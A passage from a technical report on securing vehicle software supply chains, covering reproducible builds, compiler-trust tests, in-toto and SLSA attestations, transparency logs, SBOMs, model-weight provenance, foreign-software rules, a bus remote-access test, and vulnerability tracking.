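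Now suppose that all three rebuilders and the manufacturer use the same ready-made compiler, and there is a 0.1 per cent chance that it inserts the attacker's code. The probability of a false confirmation is then 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001, or about one in a thousand. Adding ten more rebuilders with the same compiler would hardly reduce that probability. A shared cloud provider or administrator can have a similar effect.

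In a paper that Reproducible Builds (2026) summarised in June, Muto and Suzaki warn that a rebuild can repeat a compromised build without anyone noticing. This is hard to avoid because rebuilders have to use the recorded compiler to get matching bits. The paper proposes recording which files the build actually opens, so that outsiders can check that it used the intended tools and inputs.

Requiring all three confirmations also lets any one rebuilder block an update. The chance that the attacker controls at least one of them is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 per cent, and a single compromised rebuilder could hold up an urgent repair to the brakes. If two confirmations are enough, the attacker must control two rebuilders to approve a false update or block a genuine one, and the chance of that is about 1 in 3,400 if the rebuilders are independent. Debian users can already try such a rule with repro-threshold,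 which installs a package only if a chosen number of rebuilders have signed a confirmation.

Rules like this depend on having enough rebuilders. *Lila* (Malka and Engelen, 2026) describes a system that recruits ordinary users of Nix, a tool for building and installing software. After each build on a user's computer, the system hashes the build recipe and the resulting files, signs the hashes with that user's key and sends them to a server. The trial version has collected more than 150,000 reports. The server is still central, so its operator could hide conflicting reports, though it could not forge a user's signature.

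### How much software passes

Malka and colleagues ran the largest test, rebuilding 17 snapshots of the Nix software collection from 2017 to 2023. This took 709,816 package builds and 14,296 hours of computing. Nix recipes list every input to a build, and each build runs in a sandbox containing only those inputs. More than 99 per cent of packages built successfully in every snapshot. The share that matched the original files bit for bit ranged from 69 to 91 per cent and generally rose over time.

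In June 2020, a change in pip, Python's package installer, reduced the share of matching Python packages to 6 per cent. By April 2023 the share had risen to 98 per cent. Haskell packages stayed at around 60 per cent throughout. Developers had monitored the packages in Nix's minimal installation image more closely, and more than 95 per cent of these matched from May 2019 onwards. A carmaker also ships a limited set of packages that it can monitor, so it could reasonably aim for a similar rate.

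However, Malka and colleagues took the compilers and libraries for each build from Nix's official store of prebuilt packages. A malicious compiler there could have produced the same altered program both times, so a high rate of matching builds is not evidence that the tools were clean.

Old software can be much harder to rebuild when nobody has saved its inputs. F-Droid, an app store for open-source Android apps, compiles apps from source and tests whether they are reproducible. In *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem*, Nanni, Malka and colleagues (2026) retried 18,904 app versions that had once passed this test. They could still build 83.7 per cent, and 94 per cent of those still matched, so about 79 per cent of all the versions were still reproducible. Missing libraries and other dependencies caused 76 per cent of the build failures, and in another 10 per cent the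 app's own source was gone.

None of these versions dated from before 2018, but a car may be on the road for 20 years. An investigator in 2046 can rebuild a 2026 release only if the manufacturer has kept its source code, the compiler, every library and the build instructions. Storing them is much easier than trying to find them later.

Python packages have particularly low rates of identical rebuilds. Dietrich, Sun and colleagues studied 12,180 releases with two automatic rebuilding tools, and only 15.4 and 19.1 per cent of the rebuilds produced identical files, according to a summary of their paper in the July report from Reproducible Builds. They then wrote a program that ignores differences classed as harmless, and it accepted 60.2 and 78.9 per cent of the rebuilds made from equivalent source.

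Researchers disagree about whether such leniency is necessary. Nanni and colleagues discuss work by Pöll and Roland, who considered perfect matches too hard to achieve for Android firmware and proposed allowing explainable differences. Malka and colleagues reply that their rates show strict matching is feasible at scale. Drexel and colleagues add that safe and unsafe software can differ by a single bit. Strict matching seems worth the effort for an ECU that controls brakes, because a mistake in the program that decides which differences are harmless could hide an attack. Even so, a comparison that allows explained differences is more informative than no comparison.

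### Debian's rule and its two dashboards

On 9 May 2026, Debian began enforcing reproducibility in "testing", the collection of packages that becomes its next release. Gevers announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian's software now blocks new packages that rebuilders cannot reproduce and packages that used to be reproducible but no longer are. Levsen explains that unreproducible packages already in testing can stay for now. The rule is therefore weaker than the headline "Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory" suggests.

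Maintainers can also ask for exceptions. One release manager's list, published by Debian (2026), includes a standing waiver for the Linux kernel, dated 27 June, and temporary waivers for versions of the GCC compiler, Python and gtsam, a library that robots use for mapping and localisation. A waiver doesn't prove that a build failed to match, since some entries only note that a test result had not arrived. Still, a vehicle maker that relies on Debian's rule should check these exceptions, because the kernel and the compiler affect everything else on a Linux computer.

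Debian has two public dashboards, and their figures are easy to confuse. One shows attempts to rebuild the packages Debian distributes, using the recorded build environment. The other shows tests that vary the build conditions to find hidden causes of differences between builds.

| Test | Packages in the next release | Share that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding what Debian distributes | Architecture-independent | 98.29% |
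| Rebuilding what Debian distributes | Built for amd64 | 97.2% |
| Stress test | Source packages tested on amd64 | 95.2% |

The 98.29 per cent comes from It's FOSS's *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory* and covers files that are the same on every type of processor, such as scripts and documentation. Levsen gives the 97.2 per cent for amd64, the processor type in most PCs. The stress-test figure is from the Reproducible Builds dashboard, where another 3.4 per cent of packages gave different files and 1.0 per cent failed to build. The two amd64 figures suggest that the harsher test accounts for roughly two of the three percentage points between the highest and lowest rates, but this is only an estimate because the dashboards also count packages differently.

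Gevers (2026) argues that users should care most about the first test, because it concerns the binaries they install. The same is true of fleet operators. The stress test probably better indicates whether someone could repeat the build years later on a different machine.

Levsen reports a 97.7 per cent match rate for Debian packages on arm64, a processor type common in vehicle computers. At that rate, a driving computer with 500 packages would have 11 or 12 that don't match. A single mismatch changes the hash of the whole image, so the manufacturer has to fix those packages or compare the image piece by piece. Debian's figures usually don't cover ROS 2, because robot developers tend to install it from a separate archive.

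### What changes in a vehicle

Many manufacturers of embedded devices use Yocto, a build system that compiles a custom Linux system from source. Automotive Grade Linux is built with it. Yocto takes part in the Reproducible Builds project, and *From Handwritten Makefiles to Hermetic Builds*, a blog post by the engineering company Promwad, reports a reproducibility rate of 99.8 per cent for Yocto. This is weak evidence for a car, because a rate for Yocto's standard packages would not include the driving software and device drivers that the manufacturer and its suppliers add.

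Suppliers often deliver these additions as binaries and don't share the source code. A rebuilder can include such a binary as a fixed input and get a matching image. The match shows that the image contains the file the supplier delivered, but not what source code it came from. The same limitation applies to model weights, since they also enter the build as a finished file.

A supplier that keeps its code private can let a testing laboratory or a regulator rebuild the program under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the resulting hash. The public then has to trust the laboratory or regulator, but no longer has to rely on the supplier alone. A manufacturer can also compare builds from two separate systems of its own, which helps mainly against intruders. Bastin and Galowicz did this for DevGuard, a software security project, by running the same build on GitHub and on a separate GitLab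 system and comparing the hashes.

Vehicle images often contain the manufacturer's signature, which a rebuilder cannot recreate without the secret key, so the complete files never match. Rebuilders can remove the signature before comparing the files, or attach the official signature to their own copy and verify it, which should succeed only if the signed contents are the same. Android requires every app to be signed, so F-Droid faces the same problem, and its build system accepts developers' signature files for the comparison. A vehicle image is more complicated because it may contain separately signed parts, such as the bootloader and the operating system. If the manufacturer also encrypts the image, outsiders need the decrypted contents to compare anything.

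The distribution service can also cause a mismatch. Reproducible Builds (2025) reported in October that Google's Play Store had broken reproducible builds for the messaging app Signal. For a vehicle, rebuilders therefore need the hash of the file the ECU installed as well as the hash of the file that left the build server.

*Advancing Automotive Software Supply Chain Security* (2025) describes GUIXCHAIN, a proposal for cars that combines version control, reproducible builds, component lists and a blockchain, which is a shared record that no single participant can easily rewrite. The name refers to GNU Guix, a tool that defines how to build its packages from source. A blockchain could stop a manufacturer from quietly replacing a published hash, but it would also preserve a false hash, so the evidence that the hash is right has to come from rebuilding the program.

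GuixChain also appears to be at an early stage. Aideyan, Pesé and Brooks tested ways of linking source repositories to a blockchain and measured how long synchronisation took, but they describe GuixChain as a "future" framework. Their results show that such records can stay consistent, but not that anyone can rebuild a production vehicle's software.

There is no sign yet that any vehicle maker publishes releases that outsiders can rebuild. Levsen lists 38 projects that take part in Reproducible Builds, and none of them is a vehicle maker. A manufacturer could publish such releases without joining, but the other obstacles make it unlikely that many do. Reproducible device firmware is a realistic goal, though. Reproducible Builds reported in July 2026 that a public page now shows verification rebuilds of complete firmware images for OpenWrt, an operating system for internet routers.

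### Malicious source and compromised compilers

A match shows that a binary corresponds to particular source code. If the source contains a backdoor, an honest build includes it and every rebuilder confirms the match. The XZ attack showed that harmful code can enter through the source a project releases, so someone still has to review that source.

Rebuilders also need to know whether they have the source that the reviewers read. Developers often publish releases as separate archives, which can contain files that are not in the repository. In a study that the Reproducible Builds project summarised in July, Li, Jiang and colleagues tried to match 2,984 Python releases to revisions in their repositories. The usual method, which relies on version labels, failed for about 15 per cent. Someone could rebuild such a release perfectly without knowing which reviewed revision it came from.

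Compilers are harder to check because most compile their own source. In 1984, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a malicious compiler that adds a backdoor whenever it compiles a chosen program. When it compiles a clean copy of its own source, it copies its malicious code into the new compiler. The backdoor can therefore survive from one version to the next without appearing in any source file.

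In 2005, David A. Wheeler described a test for this attack called diverse double-compiling. The test uses the suspect compiler A, its source code S and an unrelated compiler T. The tester first compiles S with T to get a new compiler, X. X and A contain different machine code because T and A translate programs differently, but X should behave as S specifies. The tester then compiles S with X to get Y. If A is a faithful build of S, it behaves like X, so Y should match A bit for bit. If A contains a hidden backdoor that T lacks, Y and A differ.

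The test requires a reproducible compiler, since a stray timestamp would also make Y differ from A. T may have ordinary faults as long as it translates S correctly and doesn't contain the same backdoor. A match shows that A corresponds to S, assuming T is free of the same attack, but S itself could be malicious. Drexel and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the result when they write that a match shows nobody has tampered with the compiler.

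Suppose the three rebuilders in the example test their shared compiler this way, and T has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of containing the same backdoor. The chance that the compiler is malicious and passes the test is then one in a million. Adding the chance that the attacker controls all three rebuilders brings the total to about two in a million, compared with one in a thousand without the test.

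Bootstrappable builds instead start from a very small program that people can inspect by hand and use it to build a series of larger compilers, so nobody has to trust a large ready-made binary. Both methods need the compiler's source, but many ECUs run code built with closed-source commercial compilers. A carmaker would have to ask the vendor either to run the test or to give an independent laboratory access to the source.

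## How is the origin of each component recorded?

Carmakers write only a small part of the software in their cars. *Scudo* (Moore, Yelgundhalli and colleagues, 2022) reports that an executive at one carmaker admitted in 2020 that it developed only 10 per cent in-house. The rest comes from suppliers and their suppliers, and much of it arrives as finished binaries that the carmaker can't rebuild. To trace the origin of these binaries, the carmaker depends on provenance attestations and software bills of materials (SBOMs), machine-readable lists of the components in a piece of software.

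### Checking that the steps join up

Signing each part separately leaves gaps between the parts. Attackers once redirected people downloading the Linux Mint operating system to an altered disk image. The signatures on the individual packages didn't help, because nobody verified the image as a whole. *in-toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019) gives this example to explain the design of its framework, which links the records of all the steps in making a program.

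The owner of a project first writes and signs a layout. This file lists the steps, the keys that may sign for each one, and the files that each step may use and produce. Adapted to a brake program, the paper's own example looks like this:

| Step | Who may sign | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag the release | Alice | The repository | brake.c and a file of translations |
| Build | Bob | brake.c from Alice's step | The program "brake" |
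| Package | Clara | The program from Bob's step and the translations from Alice's | brake.pkg |

When Bob builds the program, a tool records the command he ran, the hash of every input and output, and whether the command succeeded. Bob's key signs this record. Anyone who has the package, the layout and the three records can then check them:

1. The verifier confirms that the project owner signed the layout and that it has not expired.
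2. For each step, it discards records without a valid signature from an authorised key and counts the rest. The layout can require several people to perform the same step and get the same result.
3. It compares hashes between steps. The brake.c that Bob used must be the one that Alice released.
4. It runs any extra inspections in the layout, such as unpacking brake.pkg to look for files that nobody should have added.

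If an intruder replaces brake.c on its way from Alice to Bob, the third check fails because the hashes differ. But if the intruder controls Bob's computer and inserts a backdoor during compilation, every check succeeds because Bob's record contains the correct hash of the malicious program.

The damage a thief can do with a stolen key depends on what the key is for. A thief with the key for a testing step can pretend that a failed test succeeded but can't alter the program. A thief with the build key can substitute another program, and one with the owner's key for the layout can rewrite all the rules. Torres-Arias and colleagues studied 30 past attacks and estimated that their three deployments could address between 83 and 100 per cent of them. That is probably an upper limit, since they designed the tool and already knew how each attack had worked.

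### What the SLSA levels rule out

in-toto lets each project decide what to record. SLSA recommends in-toto's format and adds rules about what a build record must contain and how hard it must be to forge. SLSA's *Build* defines four levels:

| Level | Requirement | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | Nothing |
| L1 | The build platform writes an attestation, which may be unsigned | Mistakes, such as building from a revision that is not in the official repository |
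| L2 | A hosted build platform writes and signs the attestation | Changes to the file after the build |
| L3 | The platform also stops builds from influencing one another and keeps its signing key away from the build steps | Most tampering during the build, including by insiders |

These protections work only if someone compares the attestation with what they expected. Each level applies to a single build, not to its components, so a driving program built at L3 can contain a supplier's library built at L0. SLSA's *Frequently asked questions* explains that the project would otherwise have to secure every supply chain from the beginning, starting with the least risky components. A draft described in SLSA's *Current activities* would add separate levels for how a firm brings in outside components.

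An attack on 11 May 2026 showed how much the step from L2 to L3 matters. It began with TanStack, a family of packages on npm, the main public store for JavaScript code. According to SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), the attacker proposed a code change, and a badly configured workflow ran it with the project's privileges. The code planted altered files in a cache that the release build later used. During that build, the attacker's code copied a temporary credential from the machine's memory and used it to publish 84 malicious package files. Their attestations were valid and named the right repository, workflow and build platform.

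Several reports described these attestations as SLSA L3. The SLSA project says that npm's built-in provenance reaches only L2 and that a platform meeting L3 would have blocked the poisoned cache. An attestation alone doesn't prove the level, so buyers should ask a supplier which isolation rules its build platform enforces.

An L3 platform would not have stopped an attack on 1 June 2026, in which someone used a Red Hat employee's compromised account to add malicious code to the company's repositories without review. Unit 42, a security research team, counted at least 32 affected packages and noted that their provenance was accurate, since Red Hat's own pipeline had built them. In November 2025, SLSA (2025) had released version 1.2 of the specification, which added a Source Track for this kind of threat. The track records whether a change went through the required review. A verifier that required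 this evidence should have rejected the Red Hat packages.

### Trusting a builder or testing its output

Relying on an attestation means trusting whoever runs the build. According to SLSA, at L2 that includes every developer who can influence the build. At L3 the group narrows to the platform's operator or, on GitHub, whoever controls a shared workflow that developers have to use.

Rebuilding a program elsewhere and comparing the output with the published files can reveal tampering during the build. A rebuild from clean TanStack source would not have used the poisoned cache, so its files would have differed from the published ones. But rebuilding the Red Hat packages would have reproduced the malware, because it was in the source.

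Matching builds from independent platforms are one way to meet SLSA's build requirements, but they are not mandatory. This is partly because some builds are hard to make reproducible, and partly because a firm with closed source code would have to either show that code to several outsiders or pay for several separate build systems of its own. An L3 attestation is a sensible minimum for most of a car's software. The extra cost of a rebuild is easier to justify for the few programs that control steering and braking.

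### Public logs of what someone signed

A stolen signing key is most useful to a thief who can use it secretly, and transparency logs make that harder. A transparency log is a public list of signed statements. Anyone can add a statement, but nobody can remove one unnoticed. Sigstore, the free signing service that npm uses for its attestations, runs such a log.

The log's operator hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, called the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root. To prove that the log contains an entry, the operator supplies the neighbouring hash at each stage, and the reader recalculates the root. This takes 3 hashes for a log with 8 entries and only 20 for one with a million, which even a fairly small ECU could handle. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries.

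Suppose a car installs an update only if it comes with proof that its hash is in the log. A thief with the carmaker's key then has to publish the hash of the malicious file. The carmaker watches the log, sees a release that it did not make and raises the alarm. Some cars may still install the file before anyone reacts. Having cars wait a day before installing routine updates would give the carmaker more time.

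The operator could also show the car one version of the log and the carmaker another. To prevent this, independent witnesses sign the roots they have seen, and the car accepts a root only if it has enough of these signatures. Carmakers can take part without revealing their code, because a hash discloses little more than the date of a release.

A log is useful only if someone checks it. The TanStack attacker signed packages through Sigstore, and the log entries looked normal because they named the real pipeline. However, the workflow runs that published the packages were marked as failed, and SLSA estimates that an alert for releases from failed runs would have revealed the attack within minutes.

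### How Scudo moves the checks off the vehicle

A small ECU can't check a full set of in-toto records for every update. Scudo, the extension to Uptane, has three servers do this instead. One checks the records when the image repository accepts a file, the next when the director selects it for a vehicle, and the last when the gateway sends it. Each server examines all the records and the earlier servers' results, then signs a short summary.

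The vehicle receives the software, the usual Uptane metadata and the three summaries, but not the records behind the summaries. It checks that each summary refers to the file it is about to install and that the right server signed it. If one server signs a false summary, the other two can detect this but the vehicle can't, so the vehicle is protected by requiring all three signatures.

Moore and colleagues measured the savings with Toradex, a maker of embedded computers. Checking the summaries on one of its boards took 0.21 seconds per file, compared with 37.23 seconds for the full set of records. Each server needed about 1.3 seconds. For a 187-megabyte image, the metadata grew from 0.155 to 0.504 per cent of the download.

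Moore and colleagues call the full check on the device "clearly impractical". That is convincing for a door lock with a few kilobytes of memory, or for a car that would need about an hour to check 100 images one after another. It is less convincing for the main driving computer, which could run the check in 37 seconds during an overnight update and would then not have to trust the servers.

Scudo's strength also depends on the layout, because a carmaker with a lax one would get three valid signatures on a poorly checked file. The layout for Toradex does not let the step that downloads outside components change the build cache, and it checks that the final build used exactly the files recorded earlier. It did not yet cover a break-in at the source repository, and it did not require a second build to guard against a compromised build server.

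### What an SBOM contains

Provenance attestations usually describe a build in broad terms. SLSA requires only a best effort at listing the components that went into it. An SBOM gives the details, normally in one of two formats, SPDX or CycloneDX. This fragment in CycloneDX describes an invented library in a camera program, with the hash shortened:

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.6",
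  "components": [
    {
      "type": "library",
      "bom-ref": "jpeg-reader",
      "supplier": { "name": "Example Imaging GmbH" },
      "name": "jpeg-reader",
      "version": "4.2.1",
      "hashes": [
        { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "7d1f0c..." }
      ]
    }
  ],
  "dependencies": [
    { "ref": "camera-program", "dependsOn": ["jpeg-reader"] }
  ]
}
```

The last lines record that the camera program uses the library. When someone finds a flaw in jpeg-reader, the carmaker can search its SBOMs for the name and version. If the supplier has repaired the library without changing its version number, only the hash will differ.

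The quality of an SBOM depends heavily on when it is made. During a build, the build system can record which source files and libraries it uses. In a talk summarised in the ELISA Project's *Recap* (2026), Joshua Watt of Garmin explained that Yocto tracks them by hashing each task's inputs, so each output can be traced to particular source code, recipes and compilers. Yocto writes SPDX files for the parts during the build and then merges them into one SBOM.

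Without access to the build, an analyst has to guess a program's components from the finished binary. Scanning tools search it for names, version messages and known patterns of machine code. Static libraries are the hardest to identify because the build copies them into the program, leaving no separate file. Yocto can identify them because it compiles from source and can use debugging information that manufacturers normally remove before release.

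A list made during the build can also be wrong. If a supplier delivers a closed binary, the build system can record the file's name and hash but not which libraries are inside. The supplier has to provide its own SBOM, and the carmaker has to combine it with the list from the build.

### How accurate the lists are

Suppose a camera program has 200 components, and a scanner lists 180, of which 150 are correct. The list is 75 per cent complete (150 of 200) and 83 per cent accurate (150 of 180). The 50 missing components are the greater security risk, because nobody will look for flaws in them, while the 30 false entries mostly waste time. Completeness and accuracy are hard to calculate for a closed binary, because nobody outside the supplier has the true list.

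Component lists can include libraries that a program doesn't use, as scans of Apollo by Haque and colleagues suggested. Even a correct name and version doesn't always lead to the matching source code, as researchers found when they tried to trace Java and Python packages. Both points come from 2025 and 2026 studies of open-source code. Lists for closed automotive software may well be worse, because fewer people can correct them.

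An SBOM is also easy to edit, so it needs a signature and a link to the exact program it describes. SLSA suggests using a provenance attestation to record how the SBOM was produced, for instance during the build or by a later scan.

Some carmakers are working on shared tools. Automotive Grade Linux's *AAA* describes an assessment project led by an engineer at Honda, with members from Toyota and Panasonic Automotive Systems. The project automatically tests the SBOMs that Yocto produces against written policies, such as those on licences and security. OpenChain's *AGL Assessment Automation* (2026) sets out the planned sequence, in which the system builds the SBOM, verifies it, analyses the risks, adds missing data, signs the result and publishes it.

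By March 2026 the project had a simple trial program for validating SBOMs in the newest SPDX format, for which few other tools existed. It had not yet started work on SLSA. Validation finds missing fields and broken references but can't detect a library that the SBOM omits, so the project will make SBOMs more consistent before it makes them more complete.

### Model weights and training data

Training the same neural network twice on the same data usually produces two files with different hashes. This is partly because training deliberately starts from random weights and shuffles the examples, though an engineer can repeat both by fixing the random seed.

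Rounding is harder to control. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions affects the result. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format can't represent 100,000,001 and rounds it down. The same sum gives 1 when rearranged as (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1. The graphics processors used for training add up thousands of partial results at once, often in whatever order they finish. The resulting small differences grow over millions of steps.

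Training software often has a mode that fixes the order of operations, but it slows training. Even then, a different processor model or math library version can change the result. An outsider who retrains a network and gets a different hash therefore learns almost nothing about whether anyone tampered with the original.

Manufacturers can record a model's training as it happens. The training platform signs a statement with the hashes of the finished weights, the training program, its settings and any existing model it started from. It also hashes every training image and label, lists those hashes and hashes the list. If someone later removes the pictures of wheelchairs or changes a label, the list's hash changes. SPDX and CycloneDX both have fields for models and datasets, so these details can go in the same SBOM as the code.

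A statement about how a model was trained requires more trust than one about how ordinary code was built, because an auditor can't check it with a full rebuild. If the manufacturer saved the weights at regular intervals, an auditor can check part of the training by repeating it from one saved point to the next and seeing whether the result is close. But a tolerance wide enough to allow for rounding differences might also hide a small deliberate change. Hashes of the training data don't show whether the data was good. If an attacker mislabelled images before the manufacturer hashed them, the mislabelled data will still match its hashes.

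Privacy law can also require a firm to delete street footage of identifiable people. The hash of the footage remains, but nobody can check what it referred to.

The last step before release is easier to verify. Engineers convert the trained weights into a smaller form for the car's processor, often by rounding them to 8-bit numbers. They can usually make this conversion produce the same bits every time, so a second team can repeat it and confirm that the file in the car came from the weights the testers approved.

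Maps are somewhere between code and weights. Firms make them by processing recordings from survey vehicles automatically and correcting the results by hand. If the manufacturer keeps the recordings and logs each correction like a change to source code, another team may be able to reproduce the map. The manufacturer should also sign the survey date for each section, because a map with a perfect record of its origin can still show a lane that roadworks removed last month.

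### The US rule on Chinese and Russian software

Some regulators also treat a software maker's ties to a foreign country as part of the software's origin. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department published a rule that bars certain software from connected cars if a firm under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction designed, developed, made or supplied it. The rule covers software for automated driving systems that perform the whole driving task and for systems that connect a car to outside networks. The ban starts with model year 2027 for software and model year 2030 for communication hardware. Carmakers under Chinese or Russian control may not sell cars with these systems in the US, wherever the software comes from.

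The rule exempts firmware that only operates hardware, and open-source code unless a firm has modified it for its own products without sharing the changes. It also exempts software from before 17 March 2026, as long as no firm covered by the ban maintains or alters it after that date.

Carmakers and importers have to file a yearly declaration that they comply. The Commerce Department proposed that they submit SBOMs with it, but dropped this from the final rule. Instead, they certify that they have investigated their suppliers. They must keep the supporting documents for ten years and hand them over on request. They can choose their evidence, such as SBOMs, suppliers' statements or an outside assessment.

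The rule mainly concerns who owns a supplier and which jurisdiction it falls under, and none of the technical records shows this directly. An SBOM can list a German supplier without showing who owns it or that some of its programmers work in Shanghai. A provenance attestation identifies the build server, and an in-toto record identifies a signing key. To establish ownership and jurisdiction, the carmaker also needs company registers, contracts and staff records, and for suppliers several tiers away it will often have to rely on unverified statements.

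The technical records help more with the exemption for older software. If a carmaker has a dated, signed hash of a supplier's release from February 2026 and the file in the car today has the same hash, nobody has altered that file since. If the hash has changed, signed source records can show whose keys approved the changes.

### Who can reach the bus

Ruter, the public transport operator for the Oslo region, tested two electric buses inside a mountain, isolated from outside radio signals, to find out who could gain access to its vehicles. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old model from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. Ruter reported the results in October 2025.

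Unlike the VDL bus, the Yutong bus could receive updates over the air, and its manufacturer had access to its battery and power supply control system through a Romanian SIM card. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* concludes that the manufacturer could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. The cameras had no internet connection. Møller's *Oslo transit authority tests cyber risks in Chinese electric buses* adds that Ruter found no evidence of misuse.

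Electrive's *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway* (2025) reports that Yutong denied anyone could control its buses remotely from China and said that software could not manipulate steering, braking or acceleration. That list does not include the battery and power supply, the systems that concerned Ruter. Ruter's finding is about what the connection permits, not what Yutong intends, and a bus from any other country with the same connection would carry a similar risk.

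Other countries relied on different evidence. In Britain, an investigation that ended in January 2026 also found that it was technically possible to disable the buses remotely (RSIS, 2026). Official correspondence from June, summarised by Beyond the Vote (2026), states that updates for England's roughly 600 Yutong buses are installed in workshops, not remotely. Both can be true, because requiring workshop installation doesn't by itself remove a remote connection.

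In September 2026, the Danish operator Movia released a review it had commissioned from the consultancy EY. Yutong scored 100 per cent for documented practice on software updates, and Movia saw no documented reason to treat Chinese buses as a greater risk. But EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* (2026) notes that EY used only questionnaires and documents and did not test a bus. Such a review could not have found the SIM card unless Yutong had mentioned it, so Ruter's test is stronger evidence on remote access.

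The US rule, as published in 2025, would not have applied to these buses, because it covers only vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes). Signatures and provenance records would not have removed the risk either, because a harmful update sent by Yutong would have a genuine signature and an accurate attestation.

Ruter chose to control the bus's connection to the outside world. Only one link connects the bus's critical systems to the outside, so a firewall can cut it off. Ruter is also arranging to delay incoming signals so that it can inspect updates before they reach the bus. Inspecting a binary without the source code will reveal only some of what it does, but during the delay Ruter could also compare the file's hash with that of the file received by operators of the same model in other cities. A difference might expose an update made only for Oslo.

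## Which known vulnerabilities does the fleet carry, and for how long?

A carmaker with accurate SBOMs knows which components its cars contain, but not which of them have security flaws. Researchers keep finding flaws in existing software, so a car can become easier to attack even if its software hasn't changed. The carmaker therefore has to compare its SBOMs with public vulnerability records repeatedly, work out which matches matter, and fix the affected cars.

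Each publicly recorded vulnerability has its own identifier, called a CVE, such as CVE-2024-12905. Unreported flaws have no CVE, and neither do many flaws that suppliers find and quietly fix in their own closed software. Even a perfect comparison with these records therefore finds only some of the flaws in a car's software.

### From a CVE record to a repaired car

CVE-2024-12905 is a flaw in tar-fs, a JavaScript library that unpacks archive files. Vulnerable versions don't properly restrict where the unpacked files go, so a malicious archive could overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. Haque and colleagues found it in Apollo with Semgrep, a tool that scans source code and the libraries it depends on. Suppose a carmaker builds a robotaxi on that version of Apollo. It would deal with the flaw as follows:

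1. **Record.** The carmaker's scanner downloads the CVE record, which names the library and the versions that fix the flaw: 1.16.4, 2.1.2 and 3.0.7.
2. **Match.** The scanner finds tar-fs 2.1.1 in the SBOM. This is older than 2.1.2, so it reports a match.
3. **Reachability.** Engineers check whether anything in the car uses tar-fs to unpack an archive that an outsider could have supplied. If only a build tool uses the library, the build server may be at risk but the car is not. If a service in the car unpacks map downloads with it, an attacker may be able to reach the flaw.
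4. **VEX statement.** The supplier publishes its conclusion in a form that other companies' scanners can read.
5. **Patch.** Developers switch to version 2.1.2, then rebuild, test and sign the software.
6. **Installation.** Each car installs the update and reports its new version. Until then the car is still vulnerable, even if the developers closed the issue weeks ago.

A VEX statement gives a product one of four statuses for a vulnerability: affected, not affected, fixed, or under investigation. A "not affected" status should come with a reason, such as that the product does not contain the vulnerable code or never runs it. One such statement can save every customer from repeating the same analysis.

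A "not affected" statement can become false even if the library doesn't change, for example if a later release of the map service starts using tar-fs. A supplier also saves money by declaring its product unaffected. A carmaker should therefore ask for the evidence behind the statement, tie the statement to the hash of one release, and check again for the next release.

The patch step can also fail. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), the researcher Nisimi describes projects that fixed a flaw in their main line of development but not in a version they had released. A carmaker can then install the latest release of its chosen version and still have the flaw. A scanner that checks only version numbers can also keep reporting a flaw after it is fixed, because developers often copy a fix into an older version without changing its number.

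### The US database stops analysing every entry

Many scanners depend on NIST's National Vulnerability Database. CVE records often name the affected product in ordinary prose, which software can't match reliably. Until 15 April 2026, NIST's analysts tried to add a standard product name, the affected versions and a severity score to every record.

NIST (2026) reports that vulnerability submissions grew by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025, and were nearly a third higher in the first three months of 2026 than in the same period of 2025. Its staff analysed almost 42,000 records in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year, but couldn't clear a backlog that began in early 2024. They have moved most of that backlog into a "Not Scheduled" category.

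NIST still prioritises flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, flaws in software that the US government uses, and flaws in "critical software" (The Hacker News, 2026). Critical software includes programs that run with elevated privileges or control access to industrial equipment. A flaw in the Linux kernel would probably qualify, but one in a program that reads a laser scanner might not. Anyone can email NIST to request analysis of a particular record, but a carmaker first has to know that the record concerns its vehicles.

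The gap was already large before the change. According to the security company VulnCheck, quoted by The Hacker News, NIST had analysed about 14,000 of the CVEs numbered for 2025, or 32 per cent. NIST's own figure of 42,000 is much higher, probably partly because it includes CVEs with older numbers that NIST analysed during the year. About 10,000 of the 2025 CVEs had no severity score from anyone.

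For a matching tool, a missing product name is worse than a missing score. A scanner that relies only on NIST's names will report nothing for a record without one, which looks the same to its user as a clean result. This happened with CVE-2024-58251, a flaw in BusyBox, which provides basic commands on many Linux devices. NIST's entry lacked a standard product name, although the CVE Program's list had one. A carmaker should check which databases its scanner uses and be suspicious of any drop in matches after April 2026.

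NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the organisation that issued the CVE has supplied one. That organisation is often the maker of the flawed product, so users lose a second opinion. Better records at the source may help. O'Flaherty (2026) reports in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has outlined a plan to make CVE records more accurate. NIST has asked experts to advise it by 13 October on using AI to repair its database, according to todb (2026) in *Simmering in the hot alphabet soup of vuln management*.

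### How Yocto's new checker works

Yocto, the build system behind Automotive Grade Linux, replaced its old vulnerability checker in version 6.0 with sbom-cve-check, a tool from the engineering company Bootlin. The tool can examine an SBOM long after the build, so a manufacturer can check a five-year-old release against current vulnerability records without compiling anything. It also has its own product database for cases where the CVE list lacks standard names, according to Bootlin's *sbom-cve-check updates*.

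The checker gives each possible match one of three statuses. The Yocto Project's *Checking for Vulnerabilities* illustrates them with glibc, a library of basic functions that most Linux programs use:

| Flaw in glibc | Severity score | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2010-4756 | 4.0 | Unpatched | The record gives no range of affected versions, so someone has to investigate |
| CVE-2018-6551 | 9.8 | Patched | It affected versions up to 2.26, and this image has 2.43 |
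| CVE-2019-1010022 | 9.8 | Ignored | The maintainers of glibc dispute that it is a security flaw |

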